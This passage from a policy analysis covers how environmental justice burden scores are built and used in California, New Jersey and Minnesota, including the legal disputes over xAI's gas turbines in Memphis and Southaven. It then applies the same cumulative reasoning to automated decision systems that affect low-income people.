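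The University of Michigan's *How new tools are helping officials, communities work toward environmental justice* includes a screenshot of a block group near Atlantic City with 17 stressors, compared with a county median of 11 and a state value of 13. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, if a proposed facility would touch more than one overburdened community, the department uses the highest total among them.

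Minnesota is building a similar tool for air permits, CI-MAP, which also has 26 stressors. *Cumulative Impacts Mapping and Analysis Platform (CI-MAP) technical support document* (Carr, Zaret and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes from New Jersey's approach. Minnesota compares the tract with a recognized standard for each stressor that has one, and uses the lower of the state and county medians only for the rest. It also tried to include a similar number of stressors for each topic, because uneven numbers would skew the total. New Jersey has five stressors for air pollution and two for solid waste and scrap metal, so air pollution can add more to a tract's total than a cluster of dumps can.

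Minnesota's list includes more social conditions than New Jersey's, among them income inequality, housing costs and the age of residents. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency proposed the accompanying rule on May 18, 2026, and still describes the tool as a draft whose numbers may change.

Counting stressors is easy to explain, and a resident can check the total by hand, but it discards even more information than ranking does. A block group slightly above the comparison level on 14 stressors scores 14, while one with the worst air in the state and no other problems might score 5. CalEnviroScreen would at least distinguish a tract at the 51st percentile from one at the 99th. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) discusses how a community's disadvantage might depend on the magnitude of each stressor, the number of stressors and how they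 interact. New Jersey's total measures only the number. CalEnviroScreen keeps some information about magnitude and assumes one kind of interaction, between pollution and population. An equivalent count of the AI systems that act on the same tenant would also ignore magnitude, giving a delayed payment and an eviction one point each.

### How far the rankings move

No one has separately measured the true burden on a community, so researchers can't check a burden score against it, but they can check how much the ranking depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. Huynh and colleagues did this for the fourth version of CalEnviroScreen, which had 21 indicators and covered 8,035 tracts. They reproduced OEHHA's scores exactly, then changed the method and recorded how many tracts moved into or out of the top 25%.

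| Change to the method | Share of all tracts whose designation changes |
|---|---|
| Add the two scores instead of multiplying them | 1.4% |
| Use finer-grained data for the socioeconomic indicators | 1.9% |
| Add more health measures, such as cancer and kidney disease | 4.3% |
| Replace percentiles with a scale that keeps distances (z-scores) | 5.4% |
| Make the changes to formula, health measures and scale together | 9.8% |
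| Leave out one of the four groups | 7.4% to 16.9% |

Huynh and colleagues found that 16.1% of tracts changed designation under at least one combination of formula, scale and health measures, though no single combination changed more than 9.8%. This uncertain group is large compared with the 25% of tracts that receive the designation.

The choice between adding and multiplying, which OEHHA defends at greatest length, mattered least. Using percentiles had more effect. Huynh and colleagues found that the typical gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles was 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th was 2.6. Percentiles make the two gaps look almost the same size, which favors moderately polluted tracts over extremely polluted ones.

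Rankings are least stable near the cutoff, where a change in rank matters most. A tract at the 75th percentile, the cutoff, could move by 44 percentile ranks depending on the scoring method. At the 95th percentile, the range was 18 ranks. The score is therefore fairly reliable for finding the most burdened tracts but much less so for deciding which tracts just qualify.

Huynh and colleagues compared tracts on either side of the cutoff, which should be similar in most other respects, and estimated that designation increased a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). That came to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about a million dollars each. The published version, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), gives the same estimate.

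Technical choices also affect which groups benefit. Low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants, and Huynh and colleagues found that adding other health measures would make it count for less, so tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation. OEHHA's use of emergency room visits to measure asthma seems to miss people who rarely go to emergency rooms. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with at least 30% foreign-born residents qualified. They also looked for the settings that would most help or hurt one political party, without accusing anyone of choosing settings for that purpose. For the party whose districts had fewer designated tracts, changing the weights, formula and scaling could raise that number by 39% or cut it by 34%.

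Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25% in the January draft of the 2026 update but had dropped out by July, after OEHHA added newer data and corrected errors. Across the state, 183 tracts, about 2%, moved by more than 30 percentile points between the fourth and fifth versions, according to OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026). Of these, 38 had been above the 75th percentile. OEHHA attributes most of their drops to new census boundaries.

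One of the large drops was in Bayview Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighborhood next to a contaminated former naval shipyard. Part of the drop came from OEHHA leaving out a category of diesel emissions and misplacing a hazardous waste site in the draft, and it corrected both mistakes. But the tract's population had also doubled, and the agency thinks that wealthier newcomers in new housing pulled down the population score. The long-time residents could be just as poor as before and breathing the same air. Because a tract's average can improve when new people move in, an index like this one can miss the group it was designed to find.

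Huynh and colleagues suggest using several versions of the score and designating any tract that qualifies under one of them. California did something like this in 2022, when it let tracts keep the designation they had earned under the third version. Huynh and colleagues estimate that this reduced the number of uncertain tracts by 40.7%, and that adding their own alternative model would bring the reduction to 71%. Designating more tracts spreads the same money over more places, but they calculate that adding one more model would increase the number of designated tracts by only about 10%. For the fifth version, the state has proposed including some tracts that were in the previous top 25%.

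### What a chemical company could object to

Chemical manufacturers have strong reasons to question a score that can affect their permits. Their best argument is probably that the score contains nothing about the plant they want to build. A conventional risk assessment estimates how much of a chemical will reach people and what that dose will do to them, and a burden score does neither. August and colleagues agree that CalEnviroScreen should not be used to judge the effects of a proposed project or to replace a health risk assessment. But they answer that conventional assessments usually cover one pollutant or one source at a time and can't capture everything people face at once. On this view, a regulator needs a score to find the communities that need closer study and a detailed assessment to study them.

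A company could also object that a relative score can't show when pollution has been cut enough. If every tract in California halved its pollution, every percentile and score would stay the same. New Jersey's comparison with a median has a similar effect, because some communities will always be above it. OEHHA replies that CalEnviroScreen is meant to rank communities, and it warns that a falling score doesn't prove that conditions have improved. The state needs a ranking to divide a fixed amount of money, but a fixed standard makes more sense for deciding whether a community can take another plant. Minnesota's reference values partly provide such a standard.

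Companies are also likely to object to the social indicators. A plant doesn't cause its neighbors' poverty, and its owner might say that new jobs would reduce it. The reply is that poverty, like asthma, belongs in the score because it changes how much harm pollution does. The companies do have some support in the data. Huynh and colleagues found that education levels alone predicted which tracts would be designated, with an accuracy of 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Pesticide use scored 0.52. Low education tends to occur alongside many of the other indicators, though, so it would predict designation even in an index that worked as intended. Still, a company could fairly say that two tracts with the same score may need very different remedies, and that limits on emissions would help only one of them.

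The broadest objection is that nobody should base decisions on composite scores. Huynh told CalMatters that researchers have known for decades that such scores are for exploring data. OEHHA answered that its model is transparent, fair and usable across the state, and that it follows the National Academies' recommendations, which ask developers to test a tool for statistical robustness and check it with the communities it describes. The model is open enough that Huynh and colleagues could reproduce its scores. But companies can draw less support from their findings than they might hope, because Huynh and colleagues worry mainly that the cutoff excludes communities that deserve help, and their remedy would add more communities.

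## Using the burden score to refuse or condition a permit

Unlike California, New Jersey uses its burden score to decide whether a company can build, under the Environmental Justice Law it passed in September 2020. The state's Department of Environmental Protection wrote the rules, which took effect on April 17, 2023. Antzoulis (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, calls the law the first state statute to set up a formal environmental justice program.

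### One application from start to finish

Suppose the low-income tenant lives in New Jersey, and a company wants to open a scrap metal yard a few streets from her apartment. The law covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills, incinerators, scrap yards and major sources of air pollution, but not warehouses, even those that attract many diesel trucks. New Jersey starts from a list of uses, much as the EU AI Act does, but the list determines only which facilities need a review. The result of the review depends on the neighborhood.

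The yard must also be in an overburdened community for the law to apply. A block group needs to meet only one of the income, minority or language thresholds, and much of the state does. Biryukov (2026), in *Environmentalists applaud court ruling upholding disputed regulations*, reports that all or part of 341 municipalities qualify, with more than 5.2 million residents. The qualifying areas include parts of Newark and Atlantic City but also parts of wealthier suburbs such as Voorhees.

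The company then writes an environmental justice impact statement. The statement must analyze the stressors on the community and propose all feasible measures to avoid adding to them, according to New Jersey Courts' *In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, the official summary of a 2026 ruling. The company sends the statement to the department and the municipality and holds a public hearing in the community. The tenant can object there, but the department doesn't decide by majority vote.

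The applicant writes its own statement, so it has the same reason as an AI provider to make its product look harmless. But it has less room to do so, because the department publishes the stressor data for each block group and the company can't choose a more convenient neighborhood as its example. Since March 31, 2026, the department has told applicants to refer to the latest version of the data.

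The department now compares the community's burden with that of other communities. Suppose the tenant's block group has 15 of the 26 stressors and the comparison level is 13. Because the burden is already above that level, the department must refuse the permit if it finds that the yard would contribute to the burden, for instance by bringing in more trucks. In a block group with 9 stressors, it could approve an identical yard.

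A new yard can still get a permit if it serves a compelling public interest, but jobs and tax revenue don't count toward this exception. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck advises applicants to document the alternatives they considered, because they must show that they have "no other means reasonably available". Applicants who use the exception for a new major source of air pollution must also install the most effective pollution controls, unless those controls are technically infeasible, do disproportionate environmental damage or use too much energy. They can't reject a control because it is expensive.

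The department has much less power over a yard that already exists. When an existing facility applies to expand, or to renew its permit as a major source of air pollution, the department can impose conditions but can't refuse. The company stays in business, and most of the existing pollution in the neighborhood continues.

A lot therefore depends on how the department defines "new". Under its rules, a facility is new if it hadn't started operating by April 17, 2023, if it changes its use, or if it was operating before that date without an approval it needed. A scrap yard that has run for thirty years without one of the permits it needed could count as new and face refusal. The department reasons that a facility that operated unlawfully shouldn't get the treatment the law reserves for those that complied.

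### Eighty-nine reviews and one decision

By October 2025 the department had begun reviewing 89 permits in 54 municipalities and had made one final decision, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *From Executive Order to State Law* (2025). That decision was a conditional approval, so the department had not refused a permit in the two and a half years since the rules took effect.

The approval went to the Passaic Valley Sewerage Commission, which runs the state's largest sewage treatment plant, in Newark's Ironbound neighborhood. The plant lost power during Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and spilled hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage, so the commission wanted a gas-fired backup power plant, which would be the fourth power plant in the neighborhood. Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law* describes other sources of pollution there, including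 the state's biggest trash incinerator, the contaminated remains of an Agent Orange factory, and the trucks and planes that serve the port and the airport.

The review took four years and ended with 11 special conditions, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Environmental Justice Is Here to Stay in New Jersey*. The commission must report on its compliance twice a year and may run the plant only in emergencies such as hurricanes. The emergency limit probably matters most, since a plant that runs a few days a year pollutes far less than one that runs constantly. Lowenstein Sandler describes the application as a request to modify a permit. If the department treated the project as an expansion of an existing facility, it had no power to refuse it.

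A residents' organization, the Ironbound Community Corporation, challenged the permit and joined the city of Newark in suing the commission for approving the project. By March 2026, two judges had halted construction while the cases continued.

One decision is not enough to judge the law. Counting refusals would also leave out companies that chose another site, cleaned up their designs or gave up before the department ruled. There is no evidence yet that residents are healthier. The New Jersey State Policy Lab thinks it will take time, and money for monitoring, to find out whether the law has reduced additional harm.

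### The fight over the rules

The state chapter of a scrap recyclers' association and a labor group for operating engineers challenged the rules in court. On January 5, 2026, three appeal judges unanimously upheld them. The judges deferred to the department's interpretation of its own statute, as New Jersey courts usually do with agencies, and found that the rules fit the legislature's aim of correcting a historical injustice.

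In July the state Supreme Court agreed to review four points:

- The rules cover facilities in block groups with no residents if they border an overburdened community. The challengers say that an empty block group can't meet any of the three thresholds. The department says that pollution from next door can affect a community as much as pollution from inside it.
- The rules treat a long-running facility as new if it lacked a required approval.
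- The department created its own standard for air pollution controls, and the challengers argue that only the legislature could do that. They also call the standard unconstitutionally vague.
- The department published EJMAP without the formal notice and public comment that a new rule requires. The department calls the tool optional guidance, but the engineers' group says the instruction to use the March 2026 data contradicts that.

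The demographic thresholds and the duty to refuse new facilities aren't under review, so the department would still have to turn down a new landfill in an overburdened neighborhood even if it lost on all four points. The engineers' group has also asked the court to reconsider how much courts should defer to agencies, after the US Supreme Court ended such deference for federal agencies in 2024. A change could affect many other New Jersey regulations. Outside groups had until October 5 to propose briefs, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. The rules stay in force in the meantime.

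### Minnesota's version and the federal retreat

Minnesota has proposed a rule with milder consequences. Beveridge & Diamond's *Environmental Justice Developments in 2026* (2026) reports that the rule would cover certain air permits for facilities in or within one mile of an environmental justice area in the Twin Cities region, Duluth or Rochester. The one-mile margin avoids New Jersey's dispute about empty block groups. Applicants would start with an initial assessment, and some would also need a full cumulative analysis, along with air-quality modeling and a health-risk analysis. Those studies partly address the complaint that a burden score includes no information about the plant itself.

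Under Minnesota's proposal, if the analysis finds a substantial adverse impact, the company would need a community benefit agreement, which promises the neighborhood something in return for the permit. New Jersey's law doesn't give companies this option. Public comments on Minnesota's proposal closed on July 17, 2026, and the state scheduled a hearing for September 1.

Other states have adopted similar requirements, most of them weaker. Since July 1, 2026, Massachusetts has required companies that apply to build certain energy projects to assess existing burdens nearby. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, enacted a law in April that directs its environmental department to include cumulative impacts in its permitting guidance. Inside Climate News reports that some people expect a 2023 New York law to be tougher than New Jersey's.

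The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. Now that EPA's EJScreen is gone, residents of states without their own tool have no current official figures to cite. In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed its Title VI regulations on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The old regulations barred recipients of federal money from choosing sites for facilities in ways that had discriminatory effects. The government now has to show intent.

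Intent is hard to prove in a siting dispute because a company can usually say it chose the site for its cheap land and nearby power lines. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond regards the repeal as the loss of a tool that advocates had used for decades. A community's options for dealing with concentrated pollution now depend heavily on its state, and the firm's list of states expanding their programs includes neither Tennessee nor Mississippi, where xAI built its power supply.

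### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The cumulative method is already relevant to the data centers that run AI systems. These centers need a lot of electricity, and some AI companies generate their own. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok and now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Much of the public record about their gas turbines comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, two legal organizations that oppose the turbines, so the figures below need some caution.

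The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that the first turbines arrived shortly after the local chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024. In August the county health department had no permits on file. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines, but aerial photographs in April showed 35, and thermal images suggested that more than 30 were operating. After the law center threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines that weren't in its application. The health department approved the other 15 in July. The law center appealed, and in December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot.

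On the day of that appeal, an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator told xAI the same month that its turbines there wouldn't need permits. The regulator considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than a year. The civil rights organization NAACP (2026) says in its court complaint that xAI installed 27 turbines at the site between August and December 2025. By June 2026 there were 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

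xAI did apply for a permit in January 2026. Hundreds of people came to the hearing in February, and the law center says that nobody spoke in favor. Three weeks later the regulator approved 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, as E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported.

The area already had poor air. In 2026 the American Lung Association gave DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, failing grades for ozone and particle pollution, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*. Homes stand within a mile of the turbines, and six schools are within two miles. Mississippi also ranks last among the states for both health care access and quality, so people who get ill there may find it harder to get treatment.

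Most of the pollution figures for the turbines are estimates of what they could emit, not measurements. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* says the 27 Southaven turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help form smog, as well as up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. In November, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported an alleged total of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The higher figures probably reflect the growing number of turbines.

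There is less evidence about what residents breathe. The law center cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide in Memphis after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. A change that small could have other causes, such as traffic or weather. The law center also released a modeling study, which estimated that fine particles from the turbines planned for Southaven would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. The law center opposes the turbines, and its estimate depends on how much they would run, but modeling is the only way to estimate harm before it happens.

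### The lawsuits and xAI's defense

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the federal Clean Air Act on April 14, 2026. It is seeking court-ordered pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction to shut the turbines down while the case continues. Neighbors have filed separate class actions, including one in Mississippi over noise that they say disrupts their sleep and lowers their home values.

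xAI's main defense is that it did what the regulator told it. Hardiman, in *SpaceX says Mississippi regulators approved turbines*, reports the company's argument that the state had signed off on the turbines and that its air-quality rules allowed them. xAI also argued that it is unconstitutional for citizen groups to bring such lawsuits at all.

The federal government took the company's side in June. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. The Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court in support. In October xAI told a federal appeals court that the American military relies on Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict, according to *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (Bot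 Mutiny, 2026), which cites the company's brief.

These arguments have failed so far. The district court rejected the Justice Department's attempt on October 19. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. Brown found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but that this view didn't bind the court. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. The ruling lets the case proceed but imposes no penalty.

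### What New Jersey would have decided

The Southaven plant would very likely need a review if the same site were in New Jersey. It can emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which makes it a major source of air pollution. It would also be a new facility, because xAI started it after April 2023.

It is harder to judge whether the plant's location qualifies. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) describes the nearby community as predominantly Black, and a block group with that makeup easily passes the minority threshold. But the test applies to the block group where the plant stands. If that block group were industrial, with no residents, coverage would depend on the rule about neighboring communities that the New Jersey Supreme Court is reviewing.

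The stressor count is also uncertain. Failing grades for a whole county suggest that one block group would exceed a statewide median for ozone and particles, which would be enough for those two stressors, but they don't show that it is worse off than the rest of the county. Someone would still have to check the other 24 stressors. Poor health care wouldn't directly help the residents' case, because it isn't one of New Jersey's stressors.

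If the total were above the comparison level, the department would have to refuse the permit unless xAI qualified for the exception. xAI would presumably cite national security, but the New Jersey appeal court read the law as putting the health, safety and environmental needs of the community's own residents first, so a benefit to the whole country would fit the exception poorly. xAI would also have to show that it had no other reasonable way to get power. A refusal seems the most likely result, though no one has calculated the total.

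All of this assumes that xAI applied for a permit before it built anything. In both states the turbines were running before it applied, and in Mississippi the regulator had said no permit was necessary. A New Jersey-style rule would not have helped there either, because the review starts only when a company applies. The residents' main complaint is that turbines ran for months without permits or proper controls, which is a matter for the ordinary law on single facilities. Mary Rock, an Earthjustice attorney on the case, says the best available technology would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 90%. That would bring 1,700 tons down to about 170 without anyone having to measure the neighborhood's other burdens.

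The cumulative rule would have made more difference in March 2026, when Mississippi did rule on an application. In its appeal against the 41-turbine permit, the law center argues that the regulator relied on faulty data that minimized or ignored pollution from the plant and other facilities nearby. New Jersey's department would have had to count those facilities and ask whether a county that already fails the ozone standard should take a plant that adds to its ozone, even a well-controlled one.

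Two other gaps matter for AI. A data center that buys its electricity from the grid has no power plant for the department to review, unless its backup generators are big enough to make it a major source. The pollution from that electricity comes from a utility's plant somewhere else, possibly in another overburdened community. A state's rules also stop at its border, so even if Tennessee had copied New Jersey's law, it wouldn't have covered turbines in Mississippi that serve a data center in Memphis.

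### Jobs, uncertainty and blocked investment

The challengers in New Jersey argued that a stronger local economy would itself improve public health. This follows from the department's own method, which counts unemployment and low education as stressors. Suppose a block group has 14 stressors and the comparison level is 13. If a new factory brought unemployment below its median, the total would fall to 13 and the community would no longer count as adversely burdened, even though its air would be no cleaner.

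The department replied that it can't easily quantify economic benefits when reviewing an application and can't enforce promises of growth. The court agreed, and noted that the legislature had left economic growth out of this law although other environmental laws in the state include it. The enforcement argument is more convincing than the measurement argument, because the department already measures unemployment in every block group. But if a factory does create jobs for the people who live beside it, the improvement will show up in later data and count in the next review.

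A plant's jobs may go to people who live elsewhere, while the children with asthma live next door. Memphis tried to deal with this by setting aside 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its facilities. Minnesota's benefit agreements would make such bargains part of the permit process. Some residents might prefer a new clinic and a controlled plant to neither. But a poor community is in a weak position to bargain, which is a reason to keep a limit that a company can't pay to exceed.

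Businesses also complain about uncertainty. The scrap recyclers called the rules an "existential threat" to their industry, and the New Jersey Business and Industry Association says they have had a chilling effect. The complaint about uncertainty has some support, since 89 reviews have produced one decision and the wait for a backup plant lasted four years. A company can ask the department in advance whether the law covers its project, but it can't as easily find out when it will get a decision. Legislators could set a deadline for decisions without weakening the standard. A deadline would also help residents, because Passaic Valley's sewage plant had no new backup throughout the review.

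The law is meant to block some investment in burdened places. It works if the scrap yard moves to a block group with fewer stressors, and it fails if the yard moves to an equally burdened community in a state with weaker rules. Nobody has shown how often either happens. Federal standards would make moving to a state with weaker rules less attractive, but the federal government has given up the tools it had.

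AI companies are competing to bring computing power online quickly, so delay may cost them more than pollution controls or daily fines. If so, they have a reason to build first and argue about permits later. Regulators who can refuse a permit therefore also need inspectors who can shut down a plant that is already running.

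## Counting and combining the AI systems that act on the same people

A regulator can start with the people who live around a gas turbine because it stays in one place. Software that checks benefit claims acts on everyone in the state who files one, and two families on the same street may have very different dealings with it. Applying the burden score to automated decisions therefore requires choosing the population by something other than proximity to a site, then finding out which systems affect that population and what they do in combination.

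### Who counts as the community

Exposure to AI depends more on a person's status than on where they live. A low-income tenant is subject to an eligibility system because she claims benefits, a screening score because she rents, and ranking software because she is looking for work. If she moved across town, the same kinds of system would still act on her. If she came into money and bought a house, even next door to her old apartment, most of them would stop. One app may set the pay of gig workers who live all over a city.

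Under EPA's 2022 report on cumulative impacts, the community being assessed could be a group such as claimants or renters. State borders would still matter, because each state runs its own version of programs such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

The main exception is surveillance. Cameras, license plate readers and software that predicts where crimes will happen act on whoever lives in an area or passes through it, so a census tract would be a sensible unit for counting them. Some systems used in schools also depend on where people live. *Austerity Intelligence* (De Liban, 2025) describes principals and police using AI to predict which students might commit crimes, and quotes a deputy sheriff saying that officers then "make their lives miserable until they move or sue." A family can escape that system by leaving the area, but moving across town won't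 correct an error in its benefits record.

Grouping people by status makes the data harder to find. Surveys can show how many renters also receive food stamps, but no public dataset shows which automated systems act on them. De Liban points out that most private companies don't have to disclose that they use AI. An assessor would need a rough stand-in for all these statuses, and income is the obvious one, since people with low incomes are more likely to claim benefits and to rent.

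### How TechTonic Justice counted 92 million people

De Liban, who founded the nonprofit TechTonic Justice after 12 years as a legal aid lawyer, made the first attempt at a national count, using income to define the population. TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI*, published in November 2024, covers the 92 million people in the US states with incomes below 200% of the federal poverty line. De Liban concluded that essentially all of them have some basic aspect of their lives decided by AI.

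He counted the people exposed to AI-related decisions in each program and market that low-income people depend on. For example, every state now uses AI to determine Medicaid eligibility, according to The Nation's *We All Hate AI*, so all 73 million people in the program count as exposed.

| Domain | Low-income people exposed | Decisions included |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million | Eligibility, home care, approval of treatments |
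| SNAP (food stamps) | 42 million | Eligibility, fraud detection |
| Housing | 39.8 million | Landlords' background screening |
| Employment | 32.4 million low-wage workers | Hiring, monitoring and evaluation; gig workers' pay |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million | Approval of treatments |
| Medicare Advantage (private plans within Medicare) | 16.5 million | Approval of treatments |
| Schools | 13.25 million children | Predictions of dropping out or committing crimes |
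| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million | Eligibility, enforcement of asset limits |
| Language services | 5 million | Translation in public offices, clinics and courts |
| Domestic violence | 2 million | Police assessments of the risk of further violence |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 million | Eligibility, identity checks, fraud detection |
| Child welfare | 72,000 children | Predictions of neglect |

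The total depends on what counts as AI. TechTonic Justice uses a broad definition and treats today's AI as the latest stage in decades of automation. The Canadian government's definition of an automated decision system, which Aspen Digital reproduces, is similarly broad, covering any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, including systems that follow fixed rules. Under a definition like that, a program that compares a payslip with an income limit counts as much as a neural network.

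The 92 million figure is a poor measure of how far recent AI has spread, and readers who think of AI as chatbots could easily misread it. But the broad definition makes sense for measuring a burden, because the tenant loses the same money whether a neural network or a faulty rule stops her benefits.

The domain counts also give a rough idea of how much exposure overlaps. They add up to about 266 million, an average of 2.9 domains for each of the 92 million people. The true average may be lower because some low-wage workers live in households above the income line. Without the employment row, it is 2.5. The number of systems per person is probably higher than the number of domains, since Medicaid alone involves several kinds of decision. The Federation of American Scientists lists treatment approval, risk scoring, triage and fraud detection among the automated decisions that affect patients.

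A cumulative assessment has to distinguish people who appear in one row from people who appear in seven, and an average can't do that. Making the distinction would require linking the domains through a survey, or at least estimating how often people belong to several at once.

The list is also getting longer. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported in November that states are turning to AI to find mistakes in food stamp (SNAP) applications, where confusion and accidental errors are common. The Nation reports that the federal government gave Palantir a contract without competitive bidding for an AI system to look for SNAP fraud. A family on food stamps can become subject to both systems without doing anything new. In Britain, the charity Glitch found that AI, algorithms or automation are probably in use at almost every stage of Universal Credit, the country's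 main benefit for people on low incomes.

### Why exposure is not harm

The 92 million figure shows how many people automated decisions reach, but not how often or how strongly. It counts a family the same whether a computer approves their food stamps within a minute or wrongly stops them. The executive summary of *Inescapable AI* acknowledges that the decisions "may not be universally negative". The Social Security count includes planned uses of AI as well as current ones.

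De Liban argues that nobody has so far used AI to improve access to jobs, housing or benefits on a scale that matches the harm it has done. His experience as a legal aid lawyer is relevant, but people seek legal aid because something has gone wrong, so his cases would not include claims that went through smoothly.

Some of the harm is well documented. In 2013 Michigan introduced an automated system to detect unemployment insurance fraud. The Nation reports that it accused more than 60,000 people over two years, often with penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and that the state's auditor general later found 93% of the accusations wrong. That implies about 56,000 people were falsely accused. TechTonic Justice puts the number at 40,000, probably because the two count different sets of cases. Thousands of people were arrested, went bankrupt or were evicted. In Arkansas, an automated system cut home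 care for about 4,000 people with severe disabilities until a court ordered the state to stop using it.

These cases show how bad a failure can be but not how common failures are. Even Michigan's 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong. An ordinary claimant's chance of being falsely accused depends on how many people claimed, and was much lower. To score a burden, an assessor would need that chance for each system, the harm each mistake does and the time it takes to reverse. Reversal can be slow even for capable people. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, describe Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan who was eligible for Medicaid but lost out in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. She needed months to get the decision reversed and wanted to give up several times.

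### Adding up, correlation and chaining

Suppose an assessor did have error rates for the five systems that act on the tenant, and that each one wrongly refuses 5% of the people it handles. (For the chatbot, bad advice can count as a refusal.) If the errors are independent, the chance that she gets through all five unharmed is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times:

Chance of at least one wrongful refusal = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

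An error rate that looks small in each review affects more than one person in five. At an error rate of 10%, the share of people affected is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Errors may not be independent, because systems often share a model, a supplier or a data file. If all five systems use the same wrong records, they make mistakes about the same people, so only 5% of people are wrongfully refused, but each of them is refused five times. Reality is likely to be somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. The table shows both extremes for 100,000 people, and a middle case in which a shared wrong record causes all five systems to refuse 2% of people and the remaining errors are independent.

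| Number of wrongful refusals | Independent errors | Shared wrong record for 2% of people | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77,378 | 83,891 | 95,000 |
| One | 20,363 | 13,246 | 0 |
| Two to four | 2,259 | 863 | 0 |
| All five | Fewer than 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

In all three columns, each system wrongly refuses 5% of people, for a total of 25,000 refusals. Five separate audits would therefore give the same results for every column. An assessor can tell the columns apart only by following the same people from one system to the next.

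Which column is worst depends on whether approval by one system can make up for refusal by another. Five landlords are substitutes, because the tenant needs only one apartment. After four refusals she has lost time and application fees, but she is left without a home only if the fifth landlord also refuses. For landlords, the bottom row therefore matters most, because it shows systemic exclusion, where every decision-maker in a domain refuses the same person. Her benefits, apartment, job and loan are not substitutes, and losing any one of them hurts. Correlation between those decisions has the advantage of sparing most people entirely, but it concentrates the losses on a few.

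Errors can also pass from one system to another, as when the screening company buys the lender's score. De Liban saw this among his clients. Some benefits have strict limits on what a recipient may own. When software wrongly matched people with somebody else's bank accounts or property, their benefits stopped because the rules were correctly applied to false information.

One system's mistake can also create an accurate record that counts against the person in the next system. Suppose the benefits system wrongly stops payments to 5% of tenants, half of them miss their rent as a result, and the screening company refuses anyone who has missed rent. Suppose the company also wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else through its own independent mistakes. About 7.4% of tenants would then miss out on an apartment because of an error, but the company's audit would find an error rate of about 5%, since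 the missed rent was real. Michigan's false fraud accusations probably had similar effects, because lenders and landlords check for bankruptcies and evictions.

### People whom every system fails

The calculation does not show how strongly the errors of real systems correlate. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* for commercial AI services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Using 11 datasets and results from 2020 to 2022, they compared three services on each of three tasks: recognizing spoken commands, reading emotions in faces and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

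On a dataset of spoken digits, the three services got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. In all 11 datasets, shared failures were more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

Improving a single service did little for the people whom every service failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose noticeably from one year to the next. Recordings, images and texts that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. In one dataset, Amazon's service stopped misjudging 78 texts that every service had got wrong, but started misjudging 78 others that its competitors also got wrong. This is a problem for laws like the EU AI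 Act, which require each provider to reduce its own system's errors, because the improvements may mostly reach people who already had an alternative that worked.

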